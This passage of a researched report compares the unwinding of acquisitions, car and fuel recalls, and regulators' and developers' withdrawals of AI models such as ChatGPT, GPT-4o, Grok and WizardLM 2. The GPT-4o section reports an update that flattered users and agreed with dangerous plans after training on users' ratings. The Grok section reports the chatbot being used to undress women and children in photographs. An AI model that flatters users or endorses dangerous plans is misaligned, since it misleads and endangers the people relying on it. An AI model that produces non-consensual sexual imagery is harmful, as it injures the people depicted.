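| First formal limit on integration | June 2020, a hold-separate order | None publicly known before the order to withdraw |
| Order to undo the deal | November 2021, repeated in October 2022 | April 2026 |
| Separation | June 2023 | About 1 September 2026 |
| Total time | 37 months | 8 months |
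| What Meta paid | $315–400 million | About $2 billion |
| What Meta received | $53 million | Reportedly about $2 billion |

Giphy took about as long to separate as Freedom Innovations, the prosthetics company that Ottobock had to sell. In both cases, there was still a business to sell after three years because of a hold-separate arrangement. Manus apparently had no such protection at first, but Beijing acted before Meta could absorb it. Manus still had its own name, product and founders, and in February it had launched its agents on Telegram, which competes with Meta's WhatsApp.

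Manus also had people ready to take over. Its founders knew how to run it, and its earlier investors had the money and a reason to want it back, since it was growing quickly. By contrast, after Meta stopped fighting the CMA, it took another seven months to announce a buyer for Giphy. Both products were sizeable. When Meta bought Manus, it said the agent served "millions of users and businesses", Fortune reported. But Manus's customers could keep using the same agent under a new owner, so the separation disrupted them much less than withdrawing the product would have.

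The authorities in both countries had leverage over the companies and people who had to carry out their orders. Giphy had no staff or revenue in Britain, but Meta had a large advertising business there, and the CMA could fine it up to 5 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking a hold-separate order. Facebook is blocked in China, but Chinese advertisers seeking customers abroad provided about a tenth of Meta's revenue in 2024. Beijing also had power over Manus's founders and Tencent, whose main business is in China.

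Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much each of these mattered. There is no public evidence that China threatened Meta's advertising revenue. The reported travel bar may not have changed what the founders did, since they might have welcomed independence on these terms anyway. But a government with no hold over the sellers or buyers would have had to rely on Meta alone, and Meta had insisted that the deal was legal.

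### What Meta and Manus could not give back

Meta's engineers had five months to work with Manus before the data firewall. They could learn which designs worked, which failed and what customers were willing to pay for. Meta may also have kept work that its employees had done with Manus's tools by moving projects onto its own systems.

Meta then built its own agent, Muse. According to Deutscher, Meta stepped up this work after the Manus deal collapsed. There is no public evidence that Muse uses anything from Manus, and many companies were building agents at the time. It would be very hard for an outsider to tell whether Muse draws on Manus, because general lessons about agent design would leave no trace in the code.

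Manus also kept what it had gained. It had added several hundred million dollars in annual revenue with help from Meta's advertising system, and presumably kept many of the new customers. Its staff had seen something of how a much larger company worked. But some users lost any work they had not copied in time.

How much these leftovers matter depends on the order's purpose. Competition authorities want an independent competitor, and Manus has become one again. If Beijing wanted to keep Manus's methods from an American company, it probably acted too late to do so completely. It may have had more success if it mainly wanted to discourage similar sales. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the order could deter American technology companies from attempting such deals.

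### Was the Chinese order legitimate?

China argued publicly that companies must follow its laws when they invest abroad, export technology, transfer data or take part in cross-border acquisitions. Manus's business began in China, and a country could reasonably object if a company avoided its export controls by moving its headquarters and then selling itself to a foreign buyer. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to China and some American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Su thought the order mirrored those policies.

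Meta answered that it had bought a Singapore company, that most of the company's employees worked there, and that it had broken no law. No one can properly judge between these positions, because officials never said publicly which technology worried them, when it had left China, or why a narrower remedy, such as a ban on transferring certain code, would not have been enough. Other founders who have moved from China to Singapore can't tell from the commission's one-line statement whether they may sell their companies.

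Meta also had little prospect of an appeal. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, a security-review decision made according to the law is final. American reviews of foreign investment are secretive too, but they must meet minimum standards. In *Ralls Corporation v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to give up wind farms it had bought near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

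The reported travel bar is the hardest part to defend. Courts in many countries can take away the passport of someone charged with a crime, but no charge against Manus's founders is publicly known. Many legal systems would not let officials confine executives to the country during a merger review. Founders who cannot leave can hardly negotiate freely, so even an agreement to buy the company back is weak evidence that they wanted to.

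The CMA's order has critics as well. Meta objected to a British agency deciding the fate of an American company with no British revenue, and the CMA's case rested partly on a forecast that Giphy would become a serious competitor in advertising. But the CMA published its evidence and reasoning at length, and Meta could challenge them before independent judges, who agreed with it on one point. The second decision came 11 months after the first, but the delay did limited damage because the hold-separate order was still in force. That order had come too late, however, to save the advertising business that Facebook closed when it bought Giphy.

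## Product recalls and bans: airbags, car software and leaded petrol

Giphy and Manus each had a single owner, so a government that wanted to undo the purchase knew whom to order. A dangerous product may have millions of owners, most of whom did nothing wrong and some of whom the manufacturer cannot find. How far a regulator can withdraw it depends a great deal on the kind of product. An airbag stays in a car until a mechanic replaces it, whereas a carmaker can change a connected car's software remotely overnight. Drivers burn petrol within weeks of buying it, so a ban on leaded petrol takes effect quickly once refiners obey, but nobody can recover the lead that cars have already emitted.

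### How an American car recall works

A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days. It must then write to the owners, normally within 60 days, and fix the defect free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate on its own, starting with a preliminary evaluation and moving to an engineering analysis if the evidence is strong enough. If the company then refuses to start a recall, NHTSA can order one, but it may have to defend the order in court.

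The carmaker reports each quarter how many vehicles it has fixed. It separately counts the owners whose recall letters were returned and the vehicles that have been scrapped, stolen or exported. In a small Toyota recall of cars whose driver's airbag might not inflate, repairs slowed over time, as they usually do. Toyota had fixed 1,389 of the 1,716 cars, or 81 percent, by mid-2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V040* (2026). It fixed 660 in the first few weeks and 444 in the next quarter, but only 30 in the latest one. It could not deliver letters to 135 owners.

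Federal law does not require private owners to bring in a recalled car for repair, nor does it stop used-car dealers from selling one unrepaired. Recalls therefore work best with owners who read the notice and have time to visit a dealer.

### Takata's airbags

An airbag inflator is a metal canister of propellant that burns in a fraction of a second and fills the bag with gas. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate, which was cheap but sensitive to moisture. Years of heat and humidity make the propellant more porous, according to a monitor's report quoted by the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Porous propellant burns too fast, and the pressure can burst the canister, throwing pieces of metal at the driver. The danger therefore grows as the inflator ages, and it is greatest in cars along the hot, humid Gulf of Mexico.

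An airbag inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004. Honda's first recall, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars because Takata blamed manufacturing errors in certain batches. Carmakers recalled more batches over the next five years as other inflators burst, and then started regional recalls in humid states. By November 2014 they had repaired about 6 percent of the affected vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). NHTSA demanded that the recalls cover the whole country. Takata objected that this could lead to more deaths by worsening the shortage of replacement parts. The company had an obvious interest in a smaller recall, but its objection was reasonable, since a part used in Minnesota could not go to an older car in Florida.

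NHTSA responded by recalling the cars nationally but having the most dangerous ones repaired first. In May 2015 Takata admitted the defect and signed a consent order, which required it to publicise the recalls and test whether the replacement inflators would last. A second consent order that November set a penalty of $200 million, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Takata had to pay $70 million in cash and would owe the rest only if it broke its commitments or NHTSA discovered further violations. It also had to phase out the propellant and accept an independent monitor for five years.

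On the same day, NHTSA issued a Coordinated Remedy Order to the carmakers under the TREAD Act of 2000, which lets the agency speed up a recall. NHTSA first had to find that delay risked death or serious injury, that carmakers could go faster if they found more parts or repair shops, and that they would otherwise not finish within a reasonable time (NHTSA, 2015). The order sorted vehicles into priority groups by age, climate and inflator position. Carmakers had until the end of 2017 to finish the most urgent groups. NHTSA later extended the schedule to twelve groups as the recall grew.

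| Date | Under recall in the US | Progress | Known US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | About 8 million vehicles | About 6% of vehicles repaired | 4 |
| October 2015 | 23.4 million inflators | 22.5% repaired | 7 |
| Around the end of 2019 | About 56 million inflators | 36 million repaired, or 64% | 16 |
| 2026 | About 67 million inflators in more than 40 million vehicles | All but about 4.8 million vehicles repaired or off the road | 28 |

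The 2015 figures come from *Takata Recall Update*, and the 2019 figures come from Axios (2020) and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls*. The latest figures come mostly from *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* by Dealership Guy, a trade newsletter that cites the vehicle-history company CARFAX. Those latest figures imply a completion rate of about 88 percent if cars that have left the road count as completed.

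The recall kept growing because in 2016, after three research organisations had studied Takata's inflators, NHTSA decided that all the front ones without a drying agent would eventually become dangerous. Carmakers also had to repair many cars twice. They had first fitted new inflators of the same design, since a new one was safer than an old one, and later had to replace those too.

NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths, 21 of which became known after October 2015, and another 400 people have been injured. An earlier national recall would probably have prevented some of these deaths, though the shortage of parts would have limited how many. In 2017 Takata pleaded guilty to fraud and agreed to pay $1 billion, including $125 million for injured people and $850 million for carmakers. It filed for bankruptcy that June.

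### The last unrepaired cars

Older cars are less likely to be repaired in any recall. In 2016 J.D. Power, a market research firm, reported a completion rate of 73 percent for cars from model years 2013 to 2017 but 44 percent for those from 2003 to 2007. NHTSA told Axios that many of the remaining Takata cars were old and no longer belonged to their first owner. A carmaker may have no current address for a car's third owner, who may never have visited one of its dealers and may be unable to take a day off work for the repair. Some inflators have also been moved to other cars. In 2017 an airbag salvaged from a wrecked Honda badly injured a young driver in Nevada, who had no way of knowing that it was in her car.

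Repairs have therefore slowed. Carmakers made 7.5 million in 2019, but Dealership Guy reports that the number of unrepaired vehicles fell only from 6 million to 4.8 million over the latest two years, and some of those 1.2 million were probably scrapped rather than repaired. In February 2026 FCA, which makes Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, told the owners of about 225,000 unrepaired cars not to drive them, according to CollisionWeek's *FCA Issues ‘Do Not Drive’ Warning for 225,000 Vehicles* (2026). Because the propellant decays, an unrepaired car is more dangerous now than it was in 2015, so the 12 percent of cars still unrepaired may carry much more than 12 percent of the original risk.

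Carmakers can still get old cars repaired if they try hard enough. NHTSA reported that the repair rate for 2006 Ford Rangers under a do-not-drive warning rose from 6 to 82 percent in ten months of 2018. For the most dangerous Hondas, from model years 2001 to 2003, the rate reached 96 percent. According to NHTSA's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, some companies sent mechanics to owners' homes, used data analysis to find owners, and asked state motor vehicle departments for help.

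Australia made the Takata recall compulsory in 2018, and its states refused to register many of the unrepaired cars. By early 2021 carmakers had replaced or otherwise accounted for nearly all of the roughly four million inflators. American states could also refuse to register unrepaired cars, but owners who cannot get to a dealer might then lose the use of a car they need for work, or drive it unregistered.

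### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla can usually fix a car's software without finding the owner, much as a company can change an AI model that runs on its own servers. In one recall, all 25 affected cars had installed the new software before the deadline for notifying their owners by letter, so Tesla (2025) told NHTSA that it would not send any.

Autopilot, the subject of a far larger recall, steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. It examined 956 crashes and set aside about half because they were unrelated or lacked enough information. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Another 111 cars left the road after the driver accidentally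 turned off Autopilot's steering, and 145 left the road on slippery surfaces. In at least 13 fatal crashes, the driver had apparently misused the system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over.

After two months of meetings with the agency, Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot in December 2023, though it said it disagreed with the agency's analysis. Its software update enlarged some warnings, checked drivers more strictly in certain situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. It also added an optional setting that let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of a lever instead of two. With that setting on, turning the wheel hard enough to cancel the automatic steering also cancelled the cruise control, and the car slowed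 noticeably.

The update reached 90 percent of the 2,031,220 cars by the end of March 2024 and 98.8 percent by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Tesla fixes a much smaller share of cars when the repair requires a workshop visit. In a recall for a trim panel that could fall off, it had fixed only 46 percent of 46,096 vehicles about six months after it began writing to owners (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V170*, 2026). These vehicles were also recent, so age cannot explain the difference.

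But NHTSA soon doubted that the Autopilot update had worked. In April 2024 it closed its original investigation and opened another, called a recall query, into the fix. It already knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, including all three types it had found earlier (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). When engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while the car was moving (NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024).

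We cannot tell from twenty crashes whether the update made driving safer without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot before and after it. NHTSA asked Tesla for those mileage figures. The tests are stronger evidence of a weak repair, at least for drivers who cover the camera. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told Fortune (2024) that you can look at the road and still be "a million miles away in your head". If she is right, no warning system will fully solve the problem, and Tesla would have to limit where or how drivers can use Autopilot.

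The inquiry into the fix was still open in October 2025, according to CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software*, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result since. In January 2026, during a dispute with California over misleading advertising, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. The change also pushed customers towards Full Self-Driving, which costs $99 a month, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Full Self-Driving also requires supervision, and in March 2026 NHTSA moved an investigation of it to the engineering stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026).

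Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, provides a clearer example of an update that reached every car without removing the fault. Its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo finished updating all the affected cars on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after that date. The agency opened a recall query in November 2026, according to an NHTSA investigation record.

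A recall's completion rate measures only the share of units repaired. If all the units are equally dangerous, the share of the total danger removed is the completion rate multiplied by the share of danger that the repair removes from each unit. A new type of airbag inflator removes nearly all the danger, so at 88 percent completion the Takata recall would have removed close to 88 percent of the total. If Tesla's update prevented a quarter of the relevant crashes (an invented figure, since nobody has published a real one), the Autopilot recall would have removed about 25 percent, despite reaching almost every car.

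Remote repairs can work very well when the fault is technical. Tesla fixed a loss of power steering in 375,713 of 376,241 cars (NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092*, 2026), and Quartz (2026) reports that NHTSA then closed its investigation. It is much easier to test whether new software keeps the steering motor running than whether a larger warning keeps a bored driver alert.

### Leaded petrol

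In 1921 engineers at General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol prevented knocking, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment in the cylinder. This allowed more powerful engines. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl company to sell the additive. In October 1924 five workers making it at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925.

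Some scientists already worried that the exhaust would harm the public. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, opposed the additive. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and in 1926 found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that wider use might cause harm that its short study could not detect, and asked for further research. The government did not fund any, and an industry-funded laboratory did most of the research for the next four decades.

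Collingridge used lead in petrol as an example of a harm that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. By 1925 Henderson had foreseen it fairly accurately, but he could not prove it, and the government expected proof before banning a useful product.

Two changes ended the deadlock over leaded petrol in the United States. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive if its emissions endangered public health or damaged pollution controls. Carmakers were also planning to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but stop working if lead coats them. In 1973 the EPA therefore required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol by July 1974, in time for the first cars with converters. To protect public health, it also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over several years.

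Ethyl and other manufacturers challenged the health rule, arguing that the EPA had not proved that lead from petrol harmed anyone. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, but in 1976 the full court upheld the rule by five votes to four. The majority held that a law meant to prevent harm lets an agency act on a significant risk before it can prove actual injury.

The original rule limited the average amount of lead across all of a refiner's petrol. As more drivers bought unleaded, a refiner could meet that average while leaving its leaded petrol almost unchanged. In 1982 the EPA instead set a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol, and let refiners trade the lead they were allowed but didn't use. A refiner that made 10 million gallons with 0.6 grams each could sell the 5 million grams it hadn't used to an older refinery that still needed 1.6 grams per gallon.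 Trading didn't change the total amount of lead, but it meant that the refiners that could cut lead most cheaply did so first.

The EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refiners could save credits from early cuts and use them until the end of 1987, which gave the slower ones time to install new equipment. The EPA estimated that trading and saving credits would reduce refiners' costs by hundreds of millions of dollars. Some fuel blenders claimed credits they had not earned, so the agency had to audit them, though auditing a few hundred refiners is much easier than auditing millions of car owners.

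Leaded petrol was cheaper, and EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that owners had put it in more than one in ten cars that needed unleaded, which ruined the cars' catalytic converters. This became less common as leaded pumps disappeared. By 1995 leaded petrol made up 0.6 percent of US petrol sales, and Congress banned its use in road vehicles from the start of 1996.

Blood tests showed the benefit long before then. Between 1976 and 1980, the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely tracking the amount of lead in petrol. The average for young children fell from about 15 micrograms in the late 1970s to less than 1 in the 2010s. Manufacturers also removed lead from food cans and house paint, so petrol explains only part of the later decline.

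Other countries took much longer. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped selling leaded petrol for cars by 2006, after the United Nations Environment Programme had helped governments plan the change. The industry kept resisting, and in 2010 Innospec, one of the last makers of the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials, including some in Indonesia who could delay the switch to unleaded. Algeria was the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, until its supply ran out in July 2021.

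### What remained in soil and people

Lead from petrol remained in the environment after sales ended because it does not break down, and dust from soil beside busy roads still carries it into the air. In 2021, researchers who compared forms of lead in London's air estimated that up to 40 percent of it came from petrol, more than 20 years after Britain stopped general sales. Cities can cover or replace contaminated soil in playgrounds, but doing so everywhere would cost far more than the original ban.

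People also store lead in their bones for decades and release some of it during pregnancy and old age. In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children, mostly from petrol, and that the average loss across the population was 2.6 IQ points. These estimates depend on assumptions about how lead affects intelligence and how much of each person's exposure came from petrol. Still, no later treatment reverses the loss, and the companies that sold the fuel have never paid general compensation.

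Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration aims to end this by 2030, but it needs a fuel that works safely in all those engines.

### Speed, completeness and traceability

| | Takata inflators | Tesla Autopilot | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious warning | 2004, a burst inflator | 2016, the first known US death with Autopilot on | 1924–25, workers' deaths and scientists' objections |
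| Main action | NHTSA's orders of 2015 | Recall of December 2023 | US health rule of 1973 |
| Delay | 11 years | 7 years | 48 years |
| Withdrawn or corrected | About 88% of vehicles | Update installed in 98.8% of cars | All petrol for road cars, by 2021 |
| Harm left behind | 28 deaths and 400 injuries in the US, and 4.8 million unrepaired vehicles | At least 13 fatal crashes before the recall, and doubts about the fix | Lead in soil and bones, and lasting damage to health |

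Of the three cases, leaded petrol was withdrawn most completely but left the most harm. How quickly regulators act affects the result at least as much as how thoroughly companies comply, especially when each day of use adds irreparable damage.

The Takata case can also make recalls look worse than they usually are, because the defect was unusually widespread and carmakers had too few parts. Recalls often work well when a manufacturer can trace each unit. Every car has an identification number, and state registration records usually lead to its owner. Few toasters or toys have similar records. In 2017 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that consumers had returned or repaired only about 6 percent of the recalled household products they had bought, far below Toyota's 81 percent and the 96 percent for the oldest Hondas.

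Traceability helps only with finding the product. Cars with Takata airbags had identification numbers from the start, but in 2014 a recall letter was of little use to an owner whose dealer had no replacement part. Toyota offered to switch off some owners' passenger airbags until replacements arrived, and told them not to let anyone sit in the front passenger seat. NHTSA's 2015 orders would have achieved much less if other suppliers had not expanded production of safer inflators.

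Refiners also needed a substitute for lead. They could already raise the quality of petrol by processing it differently, and ethanol was known to prevent knocking before the Ethyl company existed. New cars had hardened valve seats, so they no longer needed lead to protect their engines from wear. Leaded petrol remained on sale for older cars while they gradually left the road. Without these changes, a sudden ban in 1973 would have left many drivers without suitable fuel and been much harder for the EPA to defend. Many refiners replaced lead with the additive MTBE, but it leaked from storage tanks into drinking water, and a number of states later banned it.

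A Tesla can be driven without Autopilot, so switching it off would not have required a replacement part or fuel. Tesla could have done this in nearly every car within months while engineers worked on a better fix. That would have taken away a feature that customers had paid for, and might have caused some crashes if Autopilot also prevents them. NHTSA instead accepted a recall that left Autopilot on, and opened its inquiry into the repair four months later.

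## Withdrawing AI systems after release

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can withdraw it at least as easily as Tesla can update its cars. Customers send requests over the internet and never have a copy of the model, so the company can change or switch off a hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because other people already have copies.

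### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an emergency order telling OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante also doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and objected that the company did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off access from Italy almost at once and restored it on 28 April.

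By then OpenAI had published a fuller explanation of how it used personal data and given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. It had also begun asking Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's permission. But the underlying model stayed the same, and a child could get past the age question by lying.

The block was also easy to evade. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using records from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions also rose in Italy. Some programmers had apparently come to rely on ChatGPT within four months of its public release, though a two-day drop is weak evidence of lasting dependence.

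The Garante continued investigating until November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, it alleged, among other things, that OpenAI lacked a legal basis for training. By then OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users. Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally takes the lead.

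In March 2025, a court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI, and it annulled the decision a year later. PPC Land reports that the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had obeyed the law. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), this was the only GDPR fine that a European authority had imposed over generative AI. The Garante's emergency order, which it issued within ten days, had more effect on ChatGPT than the decision, which took another 19 months.

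### GPT-4o and its users

OpenAI has also withdrawn models on its own initiative. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and agreed with them even when they described dangerous plans. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded agreeable answers. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the other tests looked good and OpenAI went ahead with the release. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

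OpenAI could act this fast because it had kept the earlier version and few people wanted the new one. Retiring GPT-4o altogether was harder. By August 2025, the model had been available for 15 months. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT that month, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some had told the company they needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" to another model, OpenAI (2026) wrote. Others had become emotionally attached to GPT-4o.

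On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested partly because they found its replacement cold, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust". This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. VentureBeat reports that software developers got more notice, about three months, before losing one chat version of GPT-4o, and could keep using several others.

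OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That was probably several hundred thousand people. The figure understates how many people had once depended on the model, because by then only subscribers could use it and they had to select it themselves.

The protests over GPT-4o show that a small group can delay a withdrawal, at least when the company is free to reverse its decision. A regulator that ordered a withdrawal would face objections from the same users, some of whom might be the people it was trying to protect. Critics thought GPT-4o's agreeableness was dangerous, and several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had contributed to a relative's suicide, but many of its defenders liked its warmth.

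### Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. People used an image-editing feature added to Grok in late December 2025 to undress women and children in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

Fortune (2026) reports that Indonesia restricted access to Grok on 10 January 2026, and that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against the chatbot over these images. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. According to the Lowy Institute, the three governments presented the blocks as temporary and said they would lift them once xAI and X complied with local law and improved their safeguards. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing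 clothes.

Malaysia and the Philippines restored access to Grok later that month, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February after X promised to obey its laws, according to AFP's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026).

The blocks produced a promise and some new restrictions within three weeks. As with Tesla's Autopilot recall, the quick update did not fully solve the problem. Reuters found that Grok would still make sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform.

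In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to make internet providers block a site. By 14 October it had made no finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), though it had discovered that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, which X fixed at once. In February, Ofcom (2026) acknowledged that its powers over AI chatbots are limited, because the Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share material with one another. The Act therefore applies to Grok's images on X but not to every private conversation with a chatbot.

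Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because it decided regulators were too slow, according to Jahangir (2026). On 26 March 2026, a judge in Amsterdam banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent. The judge also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it to make illegal images. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

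Offlimits (2026) argues that the order has worldwide effect, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. That is a sensible reading of what X would have to do to comply, though a Dutch judge would have trouble enforcing the order abroad. The penalty also stops growing after 100 days. A company the size of X could afford it, so compliance depends partly on whether X wants to stay on good terms with European courts.

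### Orders to destroy a model

A company that switches off an AI service still has the model and can use it again. In several cases the FTC has gone further and required a company to destroy models it built with wrongly obtained data. If the company had to delete only the data, it would still have a model trained on them.

The FTC used this remedy against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition for many users without asking them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Everalbum used some of the photos to train face-recognition software that it sold to other businesses. Under a settlement that became final in 2021, Everalbum had 90 days to destroy any face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, and had to confirm under oath that it had done so.

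WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a similar case in 2022. The government alleged that the company's weight-loss app for children, Kurbo, had collected information from children under 13 without proper parental permission. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the information and any algorithms derived from it.

The 2023 order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, covered both the company's use of face recognition and the data in its system. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used the software in hundreds of shops to identify suspected shoplifters, and staff followed or searched customers whom it had wrongly matched. The FTC barred the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. It also required Rite Aid to delete the images and the models built from them, and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

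Little is publicly known about whether the companies complied. The FTC relies mainly on their reports and sworn statements, and it can seek penalties if it discovers a false one. It does not appear to have published an independent check of the deletions in these three cases. Such a check would be hard, because a model is a set of files that an employee can copy in minutes. A company can also train a new model on an old one's answers, which carries over some of what the old model learned without keeping the files.

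The orders may also have disrupted these companies less than they seem to have. Everalbum had closed its app, Ever, and renamed itself Paravision before the FTC announced the settlement, and it said that its latest model used no photos from Ever's users. Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition three years before its order. None of the cases shows what would happen if the FTC told a company to destroy a model on which its whole business depended. The company's lawyers would probably argue, as Google's did about its advertising exchange, that the disruption would hurt innocent customers.

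An order to destroy a model is the closest American law has come to reversing its training. Unlike a fine, which lets a company keep profiting from the model, the order makes the company start again with data it is allowed to use.

### WizardLM 2 and the copies

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft released WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model they described as one of the most powerful of its kind. They deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

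Microsoft released WizardLM 2 under a licence that let anyone copy and redistribute it, so when it withdrew the model it had little legal basis for demanding the copies back. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had put WizardLM 2 online just as Microsoft was taking it down. It kept the model up under another name, labelled it experimental and published its own toxicity results. More than a year later, commercial hosts were still renting out access to the model.

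A stricter licence doesn't make a model much easier to withdraw. When Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023, it gave the parameters only to approved researchers. Someone leaked them within about a week. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but people continued to exchange the files directly.

These attempts failed to recover the copies, but pressure on hosts could still reduce how many people use a model. The larger version of WizardLM 2 has 141 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, and the leading open models of 2026 are several times larger. Most people therefore use them through a company that owns the hardware, and a regulator can identify and fine that company. Someone with a server and a saved copy would be out of the regulator's reach. Hosts also police their own platforms unevenly. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a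 load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many models with their safeguards stripped out stayed up.

A regulator can block a hosted AI service without removing the underlying model from use. In January 2025 the Garante blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in Italy, for much the same reasons it had given for blocking ChatGPT. But DeepSeek had published the parameters of its R1 model ten days earlier. Italians could lawfully download R1 or use it through another company without sending their data to DeepSeek. The order could therefore protect users' privacy, which was its purpose, but an order meant to stop people from using R1 would have failed.

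### How long a withdrawal keeps an ability out of reach

Even if a company completely withdraws a hosted model, another developer may soon publish one that can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay for each major open-weight model as the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests to when the open-weight model's parameters became public.

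| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
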